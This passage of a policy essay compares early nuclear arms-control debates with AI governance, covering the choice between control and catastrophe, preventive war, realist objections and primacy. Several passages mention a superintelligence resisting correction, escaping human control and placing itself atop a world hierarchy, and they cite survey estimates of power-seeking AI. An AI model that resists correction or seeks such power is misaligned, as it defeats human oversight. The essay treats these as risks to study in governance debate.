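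Whether control and catastrophe are the only options also depends on the time period. They may be over the very long run, if the yearly risk does not decline, but governments also have to decide what to do this decade. A measure that only halved a yearly risk of 1% would reduce the chance of disaster over 50 years from about 40% to 22%. Such a measure would be a middle option, and it would leave people more time to find something better.

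The first premise, that catastrophe is unacceptable, would not show that control is possible even if it were true. It is a judgement about what people should allow, so at most it implies that states ought to accept control if they can get it. Someone who thinks they can't may accept both the premise and this conclusion and still have no idea what to do.

Baruch's own speech contained a third outcome. If the Commission failed, he said, it would have "damned every man to be the slave of Fear". Williams (2005), in *The Quick and the Dead*, judges that this prophecy "proved all too accurate", since eight states held 27,000 nuclear weapons by 2005. But people who live in fear are still alive, so Williams is describing a condition that Baruch left out when he opened with a choice between "the quick and the dead".

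American officials also considered other options. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* discusses what would happen if the country had to fall back on "a purely national treatment of the problem", starting with its advantages in weapons, plants, raw materials and trained people. According to Williams, Baruch came to believe that "America can get what it wants if she insists on it", because only America had the bomb. He could hardly have believed this if he also thought that the only alternative to his plan was death.

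### Groves's two alternatives

Opponents of international control have also framed the issue as a choice between two alternatives. In a January 1946 analysis for Congress that Zaidi and Dafoe quote, Groves wrote that the only alternatives were a "hard-boiled, realistic enforceable world agreement" to outlaw atomic weapons and "exclusive supremacy in the field" for the United States and its dependable allies. If such weapons were to exist, he wrote, the United States must have "the best, the biggest and the most".

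Groves favoured American supremacy before anyone had tested an atomic bomb. In April 1945 he wrote in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (Groves, 1945) that a continued American lead would make the country much safer and greatly increase the chances of world peace.

He also set a very high standard for the agreement. Time's *The Atomic Age* reports him telling senators that inspectors would have to go into "every man's house" and "nose into everyone's business throughout the world". Until a workable international policy existed, he wanted the United States to keep making bombs, at an estimated $500 million a year. For anyone who doubted that the Soviet Union or the Americans would admit such inspectors, supremacy was the only option left. Baruch and Groves could each start with two options and rule one out, but they reached opposite conclusions because they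 had started with different options.

Groves also allowed for only two outcomes, an enforceable agreement or exclusive supremacy. He expected the American monopoly to last far longer than it did, but from 1949 two hostile powers had the bomb and no enforceable agreement existed between them.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warn of a similar mistake over AI in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that officials who see their choice as "risk omnicide or lose" may decide to gamble. Suppose an official thinks that defeat by a rival would be as bad as extinction, and that slowing down would make defeat 50% likely. If pressing ahead would rule out defeat, the official should do so at any risk of extinction below 50%. The rival's officials can reason in the same way. Framing the choice this way omits the possibility that both governments slow down, which might be the best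 outcome for each of them.

### Threats of preventive war

Even the plans for control relied on force in the end. After a discussion with Oppenheimer in April 1946, John Hancock, a member of Baruch's delegation, doubted that Americans would be willing to attack a country with atomic weapons just because it had broken the rules. He called this "the crux of the issue". A control agreement backed by punishment is a promise to fight under certain conditions. Supporters of control disagreed over whether to threaten only countries that signed and then cheated, or also those that refused to sign.

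Someone who believes that catastrophe is certain without international control needs only one further belief to favour threats against a country that refuses: that the country will never agree freely. Compulsion is then the only way left to establish control.

Within days of Hiroshima, the British philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote that "either war or civilization must end" in *The Atomic Bomb* (Russell, 1945), which a Glasgow newspaper printed on 18 August. He wanted an international authority with the sole power to make atomic bombs, control of all uranium and enough armed force to protect both. But he dismissed the idea as Utopian, because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would agree to pool its weapons.

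Russell also described a "less Utopian and less desirable" possibility. While its superiority lasted, the United States could insist on disarmament in every country unwilling to become its close ally. If "one or two wars were necessary", they would be brief and end in American victory. Russell thought this preferable to the obliteration of civilised life but feared that respect for international justice would hold Washington back. Failing that, he hoped that some power would emerge from the next world war strong enough to keep the peace. Although the article is about a "clear-cut alternative", it considers several options, none of which is a long peace between two atomic powers.

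By October, Russell was proposing a confederation that the Soviet Union would have to join. In a passage Blitz quotes, he wrote that if it refused after time for reflection, a reason for war "would not be difficult to find". In December 1947 he told the Royal Empire Society that a powerful enough alliance could say to Russia, "if you will not join us we shall go to war with you". He was inclined to think Russia would give way.

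How reasonable this was depends on how likely a later war seemed. Suppose that a war would be three times as bad if fought after the Soviet Union had the bomb rather than before, and that an ultimatum would remove the later danger whether it succeeded or led to war. The table compares the expected harm from war under each policy.

| Chance of a later war if the West waits | Chance that Moscow yields above which an ultimatum does less harm |
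|---|---|
| 100% | Any chance, even zero |
| 20% | 40% |
| 10% | 70% |

Framing the choice as control or catastrophe assumes that catastrophe is certain without control. If a later war is certain, an ultimatum looks better than waiting, even when Moscow is sure to refuse. Threatening war then differs little in practice from starting one.

James Burnham, an American philosopher and former Trotskyist, similarly argued in *The Struggle for the World* (1947) that the only alternative to a communist world empire was an American one with a monopoly of atomic weapons. The military writer George Fielding Eliot also favoured threatening the Soviet Union with war while the American monopoly lasted. The mathematician John von Neumann went further, if a magazine's later report is accurate. Blitz quotes him as saying, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?"

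Proposals to use force appear in the AI debate too. In a 2023 essay for *Time*, Yudkowsky wrote that states should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" to enforce limits on AI. He was proposing to enforce an agreement, not to attack a country before it could catch up. But he would apply the limits to countries that had never signed the agreement, and a government whose data centre was targeted might not care about the difference.

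### What Russell said in 1948

Many people remember Russell demanding a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. One source for this is Nigel Lawson, later a British Chancellor of the Exchequer, who heard Russell speak at Westminster School in November 1948, when Lawson was a pupil. Decades afterwards, in a letter that Blitz reproduces, Lawson recalled Russell concluding that America had to "launch a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union" before the Soviets acquired the bomb.

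In the printed talk, by contrast, Russell recommended strengthening the Western alliance and hoping that the Russians would see they could not win a war. When someone then asked about Britain's chances of surviving a war, Russell replied that there were three alternatives "if the present aggressive Russian policy was persisted in": war before the Soviet Union had atomic bombs, a far more destructive war afterwards, or submission. He dismissed submission as unthinkable and said that between the two wars "the choice to him, at least, seemed clear".

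Blitz points out that the condition about Russian policy matters, and that Russell had it printed in italics. He also finds a fourth possibility, Soviet agreement without war, earlier in the talk. Russell corrected the typescript before publication, so it is not a neutral record, but Blitz says Russell made few changes. Lawson replied that Russell had expected the aggressive policy to continue. If so, a listener could easily have understood him to be recommending war, even though he had not explicitly done so.

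Russell's other statements are better evidence. In *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, Perkins (1994) distinguishes calling for an outright attack from calling for one only if the Soviet Union rejected international control, and also asks whether Russell expected the threat to work. From 1945 to 1947, Russell publicly supported the threat and thought it would probably succeed. In March 1948, after the communist coup in Czechoslovakia, he still supported it but offered no opinion on whether the Soviets would comply. In May he wrote privately to an American correspondent, Walter Marseille, "I do not think the Russians will yield without war."

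Blitz calls Russell's policy a conditional threat of war and denies that Russell advocated preventive war. Perkins later answered that he did not mind what people called the policy, so long as they understood it. The label seems less important than whether Russell meant the threat. He told an interviewer in 1959 that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called." He never publicly demanded an immediate, unconditional attack, but for several years he recommended an ultimatum that he was willing to see carried out.

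The idea had limited appeal in the United States. When Russell (1946) sent an article on preventing atomic war to the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, he mentioned that five wide-circulation American periodicals had refused it. In April 1950 NSC-68, a secret American strategy paper, rejected preventive war. As quoted by Blitz, NSC-68 called the idea "generally unacceptable to Americans" and warned that responsibility for a surprise attack would be "morally corrosive". It added that even victory would bring the United States little closer to winning the ideological conflict.

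After both superpowers had hydrogen bombs, Russell again presented a choice between two outcomes, but to argue for the opposite policy. In July 1955, as Blitz (2000) recounts, he presented a statement against nuclear war, also signed by Einstein and nine other scientists, that described the choice as renouncing war or ending the human race. By the late 1950s Russell preferred submission to the Soviet Union over nuclear war, and critics accused him of favouring surrender. He was in fact campaigning for a third option, disarmament, and this was the second time his audiences had left the middle option out of his argument.

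### Partial nuclear agreements

Perkins thinks that Russell underestimated the chances of peaceful coexistence, though Russell had considered it. In an article of April 1948, Russell listed six possible futures, three with a world war and three without. He thought the best realistic outcome would be an agreement to divide the world into two zones, with neither side interfering in the other's, but he considered it unlikely. His next preference was "a war soon, ending in an American victory". Something close to the two-zone division followed and lasted about four decades. Soviet communism then ended, which Russell had considered even less likely than the agreement.

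In a 1947 article, the American diplomat George Kennan recommended a middle course of containing Soviet expansion with patience and firmness. He warned that threats could leave the Soviet government unable to back down without losing prestige, even if backing down was sensible. Blitz faults Russell for never answering Kennan.

Coexistence depended on partial agreements as well as on good luck and armaments. The superpowers and other states built up these agreements over fifteen years, and each did much less than the plans of 1946 would have done.

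| Agreement | What it provided | What it left alone |
|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency, 1957 | Help with peaceful atomic energy, and inspections to check that states do not divert it to weapons | The nuclear powers' weapons programmes |
| Hotline, 1963 | A direct link between Washington and Moscow for use in a crisis | All weapons |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | A ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water | Tests underground |
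| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | A promise by other states not to acquire nuclear weapons, in return for peaceful technology and a promise by the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament | The five existing arsenals, with no deadline for disarmament |
| Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), 1972 | Limits on missile launchers and on missile defences | The number of warheads on each missile |

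These agreements did not end the arms race. The world's stock of warheads kept growing until the mid-1980s, when it reached about 70,000. The agreements may have done more to limit the number of nuclear states. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 to 25 by the 1970s, but today there are nine. It is uncertain how much the Non-Proliferation Treaty contributed, because many countries were also protected by an ally's weapons or had little use for their own.

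ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* (2024) credits SALT with helping to slow the arms race. The superpowers monitored compliance by "national technical means", chiefly satellites, so they relied less on inspectors in each other's territory. ControlAI acknowledges that the agreements did not reduce arsenals but argues that they prepared the way for treaties that did. This is a significant concession to the middle course from a group that wants far-reaching control of AI.

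For eighty years, states have had neither the kind of international control over atomic weapons that Baruch wanted nor the destruction he predicted without it. The first premise of the stark-choice argument has therefore been false for these weapons.

### The reply from luck and lack of time

Advocates of control reply that the partial agreements came after the arms race had begun, when the best opportunity had passed. By then, they argue, negotiators could only try to manage a danger that an early agreement might have prevented.

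Advocates of international control can add that the world was lucky to avoid nuclear war. ControlAI lists the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a NATO exercise in 1983 that Soviet leaders feared was cover for an attack, and a Norwegian scientific rocket that Russian leaders briefly mistook for a nuclear strike in 1995. Survival is weak evidence that the risk was small. If the Cold War had carried a one-in-three chance of nuclear war, people would still most likely have avoided one and credited the arrangements they had.

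A one-in-three chance of catastrophe is appalling, and a good reason not to be complacent about the middle course. But it is very different from certainty, so it doesn't show that there was no middle course. A government that thought catastrophe was otherwise certain would have had reason to accept Russell's ultimatum, but if it put the chance at one in three, it would have had reason to build the hotline.

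AI may differ from nuclear weapons because governments may have less time. The hotline came eighteen years after Hiroshima, and SALT came twenty-seven years after. Governments could learn from near misses in those years because the weapons did not act on their own. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence would not allow such learning. If a system could resist correction, its makers would have to succeed on the first attempt, using methods they had tested only on weaker systems.

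If that is right, the first premise could be true of superintelligence even though it was false of the bomb. But the danger alone would not make it true. It would also have to be the case that no partial measure could keep developers from building such a system, or delay them until they knew how to control it. A limit on data centres or a short pause might fail to do either, but its supporters intend it to buy time, which Yudkowsky and Soares say is missing. ControlAI itself suggests starting with shared technical standards, shared code and outside audits, from which governments could move on to a stronger agreement. Not every small step is safe, though, since shared code might also help a lagging rival catch up.

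Lack of time is also a problem for the most ambitious plans. The atomic talks ran for more than three years without creating an authority, while the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the hotline eight months after the Cuban missile crisis.

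## The realist argument that international control is hopeless

Realists think the atomic talks failed because great powers will not entrust their security to anyone else, so more time would not have helped. During the war, Reinhold Niebuhr, an American theologian who did much to shape realist thought, had sorted plans for the postwar world into two camps (Niebuhr 1942). The idealists wanted a single global government, while the realists doubted that one was possible.

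Realists have given five main reasons for their doubts:

1. A world authority would need the trust whose absence makes it seem necessary.
2. People who appeal to the common good are usually serving a particular interest.
3. Under anarchy, states must look after themselves and worry when a rival gains more than they do.
4. Only war can punish a great power, so an authority adds nothing.
5. New weapons change how states fight but leave politics as it was.

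These arguments often appear together, but they rule out different things. Several are strong against a world government but much weaker against a narrow treaty, which is also a form of international control.

### Trust and community

The atomic bomb revived the movement for world government. In *World Government vs. World Community*, Fagley (1946) recalled that American peace groups had briefly united behind the new United Nations, but that the old quarrels over world organisation resumed more sharply once the atomic age began.

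In *The Atomic Issue*, written two months after Hiroshima, Niebuhr (1945) saw no lasting value in secrecy because he expected good scientists elsewhere to reproduce the bomb within eighteen months to three years. He thought neither outlawing the bomb nor outlawing war itself through a world government would be possible for decades.

A ban would need inspectors in physics laboratories, mines and "almost every type of factory". Niebuhr thought that such scrutiny would deepen mistrust, because it presupposes that the parties expect to fight. A report of cheating, even if only probably true, might start a war early. World government faced a worse obstacle because the world was dividing into two blocs, and he thought it would be easier to set an authority over ten nations of similar strength than over two. He saw no immediate way out of the "vicious circle of mutual mistrust" between the blocs.

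Niebuhr developed the argument in "The Illusion of World Government", published in *Foreign Affairs* in April 1949. He argued that nobody can create a government by decree, and that governments have only a limited power to hold a community together. Police can deal with lawbreakers in a society that mostly agrees, but they cannot produce the agreement. When advocates of world government cited the American Constitution, Niebuhr replied that it had perfected a union the colonies had already formed while fighting a common war. Peoples had often united from fear of a shared enemy, but he knew of none that had united because they feared each other.

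This last claim weakens the case for control the most, since Bohr and others had counted on shared danger to bring governments together. The early history of the United Nations seemed to support Niebuhr. An essay in the Virginia Quarterly Review described that history as largely the gradual loss of the illusion that nations had reached "a genuine consensus on goals for mankind" in 1945.

But institutions can also produce trust. In *World Law and World Reform*, the American philosopher Susanne Langer agreed that moral feeling lagged behind the facts: "Our interests are global, our consciences are tribal." She blamed this partly on political institutions, because people readily attach their moral emotions to them. If she was right, it may not work to wait for a world community before building institutions, because the feeling of community may develop only once they exist.

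Western Europe offers some evidence for this. In 1951, six years after the war, France, West Germany and four neighbours agreed to place their coal and steel industries, then the basis of any war effort, under a common High Authority. Niebuhr could answer that these countries had American protection and a shared fear of the Soviet Union, the common enemy his theory requires. An AI system beyond anyone's control might be the closest thing to a common enemy the great powers ever face, but only if they believed in the threat before it appeared.

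Bush's staged plan of 1945 was another way to break the circle, since it required a little trust at the start and more as each stage succeeded. Some agreements require hardly any trust. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT agreements while each still regarded the other as its main enemy.

Niebuhr still thought the attempt was worth making. He called the difficulties "practically insuperable" but ended his 1945 article by insisting that "an effort must be made or we are all undone". A year earlier, in *The Children of Light and the Children of Darkness*, he had described the world community as "mankind's final possibility and impossibility". Sabella writes in *The Peril and Promise of World Community* that Niebuhr thought the attempt to build one was all but inevitable. Others who doubted that world government was yet possible turned to primacy, as Burnham did in 1947.

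The difference between an unlikely goal and an impossible one matters in practice. The authority described earlier would cut the risk of disaster over a century from about 63% to 18%. An attempt to create it with only a 5% chance of success would therefore lower the expected risk by a little over two percentage points. That would justify a great deal of diplomacy, unless the attempt added more danger than it removed. If the chance of success were zero, no benefit would offset any added danger. Niebuhr gave good reasons to think the chance was low for "the next decades at least", but none to think it was zero.

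### Interest and the common good

E. H. Carr, a former British diplomat, made the argument from interest in *The Twenty Years' Crisis* (1939). He attacked the belief, common among supporters of the League of Nations, that nations have a natural harmony of interests, so whatever serves world peace serves them all. Carr thought this was just what comfortable countries would believe. Britain and France had done well out of the 1919 settlement and saw preserving it as peace, while many Germans saw the settlement as unjust. He argued that powerful people, British statesmen included, sincerely mistake their own interest for everyone's, and that calls for world unity tend to come from countries that expect to run the united world.

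The plans of 1946 fit this description. Baruch wanted controls before disarmament, and Gromyko wanted disarmament first. Both appealed to the interests of humanity while proposing an order that suited their own governments. Niebuhr had foreseen the difficulty. He wrote that no system of suppression would look "perfectly reciprocal" to countries without the bomb, because it could not put them on the same footing as countries that knew how to make one.

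In The Spectator's *Factors of Cohesion*, an American writer conceded in 1943 that the British had some reason for their fears about the United States. While American idealists offered "ideal constitutions", the writer explained, American realists might be looking for ways to use the country's power without making commitments to anyone.

AI governance gives poorer countries similar grounds for suspicion. Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, reports that a United Nations advisory body examined some of the most prominent international efforts to govern AI. The wealthy G7 countries were party to all of them, and more than a hundred states were party to none. He adds that many people in developing countries worry less about the misuse of AI than about being left behind.

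However, a proposal can serve both its author's interests and other people's. The Non-Proliferation Treaty favours the five countries it allows to keep nuclear weapons, yet nearly every other state has joined. One likely reason is that a country without the bomb is safer if its neighbours don't have it either. Carr's argument is a good reason to look closely at who benefits from a treaty, but it cannot show in advance that the other parties would lose.

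His argument also applies to opponents of control. Rendall and colleagues observe that much of the lobbying that promotes the idea of an AI race with China comes from the technology industry. They compare it to earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and a stake in competition exaggerated foreign threats.

Carr acknowledged in the same book that his realist method, applied consistently, leaves out things that political thinking needs, including a goal and a ground for action. Someone who exposes every ideal as a disguise for interest has no reason left to prefer one policy to another.

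### Anarchy and relative gains

Niebuhr and Carr allowed that wiser governments might do better. Kenneth Waltz was much less hopeful in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), because he traced the problem to anarchy itself. A state cannot rely on anyone to rescue it if it is attacked, so it has to provide for its own defence. Even when it could gain by cooperating, it must consider whether a rival would gain more, because the rival may use the larger share to harm it. As with the security dilemma, states face these pressures even without greed or bad faith.

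Waltz did not think world government was the solution, although some realists came to favour it from similar premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* cites him for the objection that a world state might become a tyranny serving its own interests, and that resistance to it might cause endless civil wars.

John Mearsheimer applied the realist argument to existing institutions in "The False Promise of International Institutions" (1994). He argued that they mostly reflect the distribution of power among the states that build them and have little independent effect on war and peace. In his account, states hold back from cooperation because they fear cheating and care about relative gains. Cheating is especially dangerous in military matters because one side's sudden advantage may decide the contest before the other can respond.

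Another political scientist, Joseph Grieco, expressed the concern for relative gains as a formula in 1988:

U = V − k(W − V)

V is a state's own gain from an agreement, W is its rival's gain, k is how much the state minds its rival gaining more, and U is what the agreement is worth to the state. If the state gains 2 and its rival gains 3, the agreement is worth 2 − k to the state. The state will refuse if k is above 2, even though it would gain in absolute terms.

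The calculation can be very different when a treaty prevents a shared disaster. Suppose a treaty would certainly save both countries from a loss of 100 but also let the rival catch up by 10. The leading country would value the treaty at 100 − 10k and accept it unless k was above 10. If the country thought the disaster only 1% likely, it would value the same treaty at 1 − 10k and refuse it if k was above 0.1. The strength of the structural argument therefore depends heavily on how likely governments think the disaster is.

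Rendall and colleagues argue that no state has an interest in its rivals losing control of a superintelligence, because all would share the loss. During the Cold War, they note, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They think states have a similar incentive to share methods of controlling AI.

Institutionalists accept that states are self-interested and live under anarchy, but they think institutions can still help them cooperate. In *After Hegemony* (1984), Robert Keohane argued that governments often miss agreements that would benefit them because they know too little about each other and find bargaining difficult. Even without an army, an institution can give them a regular place to negotiate, reveal who is cheating and make a bad reputation damaging.

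In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), Robert Axelrod showed how cooperation could last without a central authority. He invited experts to submit computer programs to play a repeated *prisoner's dilemma*. In this game each player does better in any one round by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do badly if both cheat. The winner was Tit for Tat, a very simple program that cooperates at first and then copies the other player's previous move. Axelrod published the result and then held a second, larger tournament, which Tit for Tat also won.

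In Axelrod's game, each player earns 3 points when both cooperate and 1 when both cheat. A player who cheats a cooperator earns 5, and the victim earns nothing. Suppose each player cooperates until the other cheats, and after that never cooperates again. A cheater then gains more in one round but loses all future cooperation. If cheating a cooperator earns *T* points instead of 5, players do at least as well by cooperating as long as the chance of another round is at least (*T* − 3)/(*T* − 1).

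| Prize for cheating a cooperator | Chance of another round needed for cooperation to pay |
|---|---|
| 5 | 50% |
| 10 | 78% |
| 50 | 96% |

Trade agreements are often like the first row, because cheating brings a modest gain and the same countries will trade again next year. A secret breakthrough in AI might be more like the last row. A winner strong enough to prevent retaliation would face no later punishment, so Axelrod's reply fails when one act of cheating can win the contest.

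Experts disagree about whether AI could have this effect. The political scientist James Fearon doubts it in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection produced with RAND. He argues that even massive economic growth from AI would not give a country a meaningful military advantage over a nuclear-armed adversary, at least for taking the adversary's territory. North Korea's population is less than half of South Korea's and 7% of the United States', but Fearon judges that its nuclear forces make it "quite secure against invasion".

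If Fearon is right, nuclear powers can tolerate a rival gaining more from an agreement than they do, which reduces a major obstacle to control. But they also face less of the danger that makes control seem necessary. If superintelligence would bring world domination, as some believe, the case for control is stronger, but it is also harder to argue that states would comply.

### Punishing a great power

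Even if states signed an agreement, someone would have to enforce it. An authority can fine a small country or cut off its trade. But if the United States or the Soviet Union had broken the rules proposed in 1946, the other members would have had to give way or go to war, just as they would have without an authority. Hancock identified this as the central problem. Removing the veto, as Baruch wanted, would have let the other members outvote the Soviet Union, but they would have faced the same choice because the Soviet Union would still have had its army.

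Niebuhr strongly supported the United Nations and did not share Baruch's hostility to the veto. According to Moore (2020), in *Niebuhr on the UN, Globalization, and the Potential for National Transcendence*, Niebuhr saw the veto as an important tool that let the great powers cooperate where they could and blocked action where they disagreed.

The same problem arises with threats to attack a rival's AI programme. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* points out that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. There is also no obvious level of progress at which to attack, and intelligence about the other side's work would probably be too unreliable to justify a war.

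An international authority would still be of some use. As the consultants pointed out in 1946, a government that seized the authority's plants would at least give other states a clear warning. Those states might refuse to fight, but they would know about the danger sooner and could prepare together.

States also keep many agreements that nobody could force them to keep. In the Gifford Lectures on religion and philosophy, one lecturer objected that measuring government by its penalties is like measuring a ship's discipline by "the suppression of mutiny". The comparison works better for ordinary rules than for rules about decisive weapons, because a crew rarely has as much to gain from mutiny as a state might expect to gain from having the only superintelligence.

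In the same collection as Fearon, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage describes penalties short of war. Governments could stop exporting advanced chips to a violator or deactivate its chips remotely. They could impose tariffs, restrict its financial transactions, revoke visas or cut off all trade. A coalition would threaten force only in extreme cases, such as a country removing human oversight from AI systems that conduct high-risk research. Brundage thinks rules are more credible if they offer a range of responses and specify in advance what would trigger each one.

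These penalties would work best against countries that depend on chips from the United States and its partners. Brundage acknowledges that China may produce a larger share of the world's computing power over time, which would make it less vulnerable. It is also hard to see who would impose them on the United States. Imperfect enforcement can still be useful, however. The Soviet Union blatantly violated the Biological Weapons Convention, but Brundage thinks norms against biological weapons at least slowed their spread to minor states and non-state groups.

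### New weapons and old politics

A realist could accept all these replies and still deny that a new weapon changes anything fundamental. Stalin took this position in public in September 1946, when he told a British journalist that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves and could not decide wars. Waltz argued more carefully that nuclear weapons had made states more cautious but left the anarchic structure of world politics intact. The history of the bomber also supports the argument, since many people wrongly expected bombers to force states into a new political order.

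Niebuhr wrote that a deadlier weapon tends to increase anarchy if it arrives when the world is "only imperfectly organized".

Fearon's account of nuclear weapons shows how much can change under anarchy. Before 1945, a country's ability to resist invasion depended on its armed forces, its economy and its allies. Nuclear weapons made it possible to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. Fearon compares earlier wars between great powers to wrestling matches, in which size and skill decide the result, and conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions, in which the side willing to run the greater risk wins. Anarchy remains, but a weak state with nuclear weapons can now deter a strong one in a way that was impossible before.

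Rendall and colleagues suggest that superintelligence might end international anarchy, either because a state with a decisive advantage could replace it with a hierarchy or because a superintelligence beyond human control could put itself at the top. Realism assumes anarchy, so it would be a poor guide to either world.

### Structural barriers to the control of AI

In 2026 Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, analysed why governments have made so little progress on international rules for AI. Much of its explanation is realist. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and has no incentive to constrain them by treaty when it could regulate them at home. China "cannot accept" verification that would give outsiders access to its training processes and confidential model weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. Other countries care more about getting access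 to AI than about strict rules, and most international institutions cannot enforce rules.

Chatham House also describes two barriers that the older realists hardly considered. The first is that, outside China, private companies make the most consequential decisions about AI, and they have far more money and expertise than their regulators. Industry estimates put capital spending by the largest data-centre companies at $527 billion in 2026, while the European Union allocated €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act. The second is a decline in shared facts. States cannot agree on how to respond to a risk if they disagree about what counts as evidence of it.

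Chatham House concludes that binding coordination appears "difficult, if not impossible, under current conditions", and that a lasting system may emerge only in response to a crisis. Anarchy in Waltz's sense will last as long as there is no world government, but most of the barriers on this list are policies, budgets and opinions, which can change. Chatham House expects decision-makers to pay more attention to AI within two years.

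The realist claim about what China cannot accept is probably too strong as a prediction. The Soviet Union resisted foreign inspectors for decades, then admitted them under a missile treaty signed in 1987. Whether inspectors could check AI work without exposing a country's secrets is a separate, technical question.

If agreement does require a crisis, its severity matters a great deal. A serious but limited accident might lead governments to an agreement on AI, as the Cuban missile crisis led the United States and the Soviet Union to set up a hotline. A loss of control over superintelligence might leave nobody able to apply the lesson. Brundage observes that earlier arms control agreements with verification took years of research and negotiation. Governments that hope to act quickly after an accident would therefore need to start preparing before it.

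### Fearon's doubts about superintelligence

Fearon questions whether anyone should base policy on superintelligence. He asks how people can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, they cannot yet conceive of. He calls the usual phrase about vastly exceeding human capabilities "more of a placeholder than a definition".

Fearon argues that if AI may have any power consistent with the laws of physics, people can imagine endless threats and no way to protect against them. The only rational policy would then be to destroy all work on AI everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing for such powers would make little sense, because no safeguard would be strong enough for a country to trust even its own leaders with them. He compares this reasoning to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they play.

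He would rather begin with what a superintelligence could not do. It could not travel faster than light. If a general privately tossed a coin to choose between plans of attack, the superintelligence could not know the choice before the order went out. It also could not reliably predict a war years in advance, because too many small causes interact. Even a brilliant design for drone swarms would need factories, and the people involved would have to settle thousands of decisions they disagreed about.

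These limits are good reasons to doubt that one country could suddenly disarm another. They matter much less for loss of control, since an AI system would not have to predict wars or coin tosses to resist correction. Fearon does not claim that the limits settle this question, and says he has no "considered views" on AI agents as a threat in their own right. He is more worried that AI will help terrorists and other small groups make weapons of mass destruction. He thinks the United States and China could have a common interest in cooperating against that danger, though he expects cooperation to be extremely difficult.

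Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat that is hard to conceive of is not necessarily improbable. They point out that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare has turned out to be a real risk. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI, superintelligent or not, would emerge by 2043.

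They are right about probability, but this answers only part of Fearon's complaint. He also doubts that people can choose sensible policies against a danger with no known limits, and they could know that a danger was quite likely and still have no idea what to do about it. History gives some reason to be less pessimistic. In 1377 the port of Ragusa, now Dubrovnik, began isolating travellers from plague areas for a month, about five centuries before anyone identified the bacterium that causes the disease. But Ragusa's officials had earlier epidemics to learn from, while governments dealing with superintelligence have only theory, expert opinion and the behaviour of weaker systems.

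## The realist alternative of staying ahead

For governments that reject international control, realists have usually recommended *primacy*, which means holding a decisive lead over rivals. A country can pursue primacy without anyone else's consent, so it avoids the problem of trust. But primacy protects the country only while the lead lasts, and in 1945 American officials disagreed widely about how long that would be.

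### The twenty-year forecast

As part of his policy of supremacy, Groves publicly called for the United States to keep making and improving bombs. He was also secretly trying to corner the world's uranium through the Combined Development Trust, an Anglo-American body that got most of its ore from the Belgian Congo. Zaidi and Dafoe report that in September 1944 he expected the Trust to control 90% of the world's high-grade ore by the end of the war. In December 1945 he put its share of world uranium output at 97%.

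In the spring of 1945 Groves estimated that the Soviet Union would need 20 years to build a bomb. His estimates that autumn were less consistent, as the historian Michael Gordin relates in *How Long Until Armageddon?*. In September he told the War Department that the Soviets might need seven to ten years at a normal peacetime pace, and less with a major effort. In October he told the House of Representatives that another country would take between five and 20 years. In November he told the Senate that the Soviets would take 15 to 20 years if they worked in complete secrecy, and "more likely the latter", compared with the three and a half years the Americans had taken.

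The Soviet test came four years after Hiroshima, slightly later than Bush and Conant had estimated and much sooner than the twenty years Groves had predicted.

Some officials who allowed for a long monopoly still rejected Groves's policy of staying ahead. In April 1945, two days after Groves had recommended that policy to him, Stimson told Truman it was "practically certain" that the country could not keep its position indefinitely. One reason, Stimson (1945) wrote in *Memorandum discussed with the President*, was that scientists in many countries already knew parts of the process. Robert Patterson, who succeeded him as Secretary of War, told Truman the monopoly might last from four to twenty years. In his memorandum, which the State Department later published, Patterson concluded that because the monopoly would eventually end, the United States should try to prevent an arms race even though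 it would start with the advantage.

A paper put to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also in the State Department's records, argued that an arms race might leave the United States less safe than before, even if it stayed ahead. Atomic weapons would be most effective against highly developed countries with centralised industries, such as the United States. The paper said there was no realistic system of inspection yet, but called for every effort to develop one.

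### How secrecy protected the estimate

Groves's forecast assumed that the Soviet Union was too poor to build a bomb soon and that it could not get enough uranium. The first assumption was weaker than it looked, because a determined government could find the money even in a ruined country. Zaidi and Dafoe cite a calculation that Soviet output in 1946 was roughly 14 times the cost of the Manhattan Project.

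Outsiders could not examine the second assumption, because the Trust's purchases were a state secret. Bush, Conant and Szilard thought the Soviets could obtain good ore, but Manhattan Project rules barred people from sharing what they knew outside their own part of the work. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, these rules stifled their disagreement with Groves. Much of the public trusted Groves's forecast over others because he knew the most secrets. Truman's belief in early 1946 that the monopoly would last also came directly from Groves.

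The people with the most secret information generally made the longest forecasts. Oppenheimer wrote in 1948 that the Soviets would not have a bomb "for a long time to come", and admitted six years later, "This was a bad guess." In 1946, the physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz had publicly estimated, based on talent, industry and access to uranium, that another country might need five years. Their estimate was also too long, but only by about two years.

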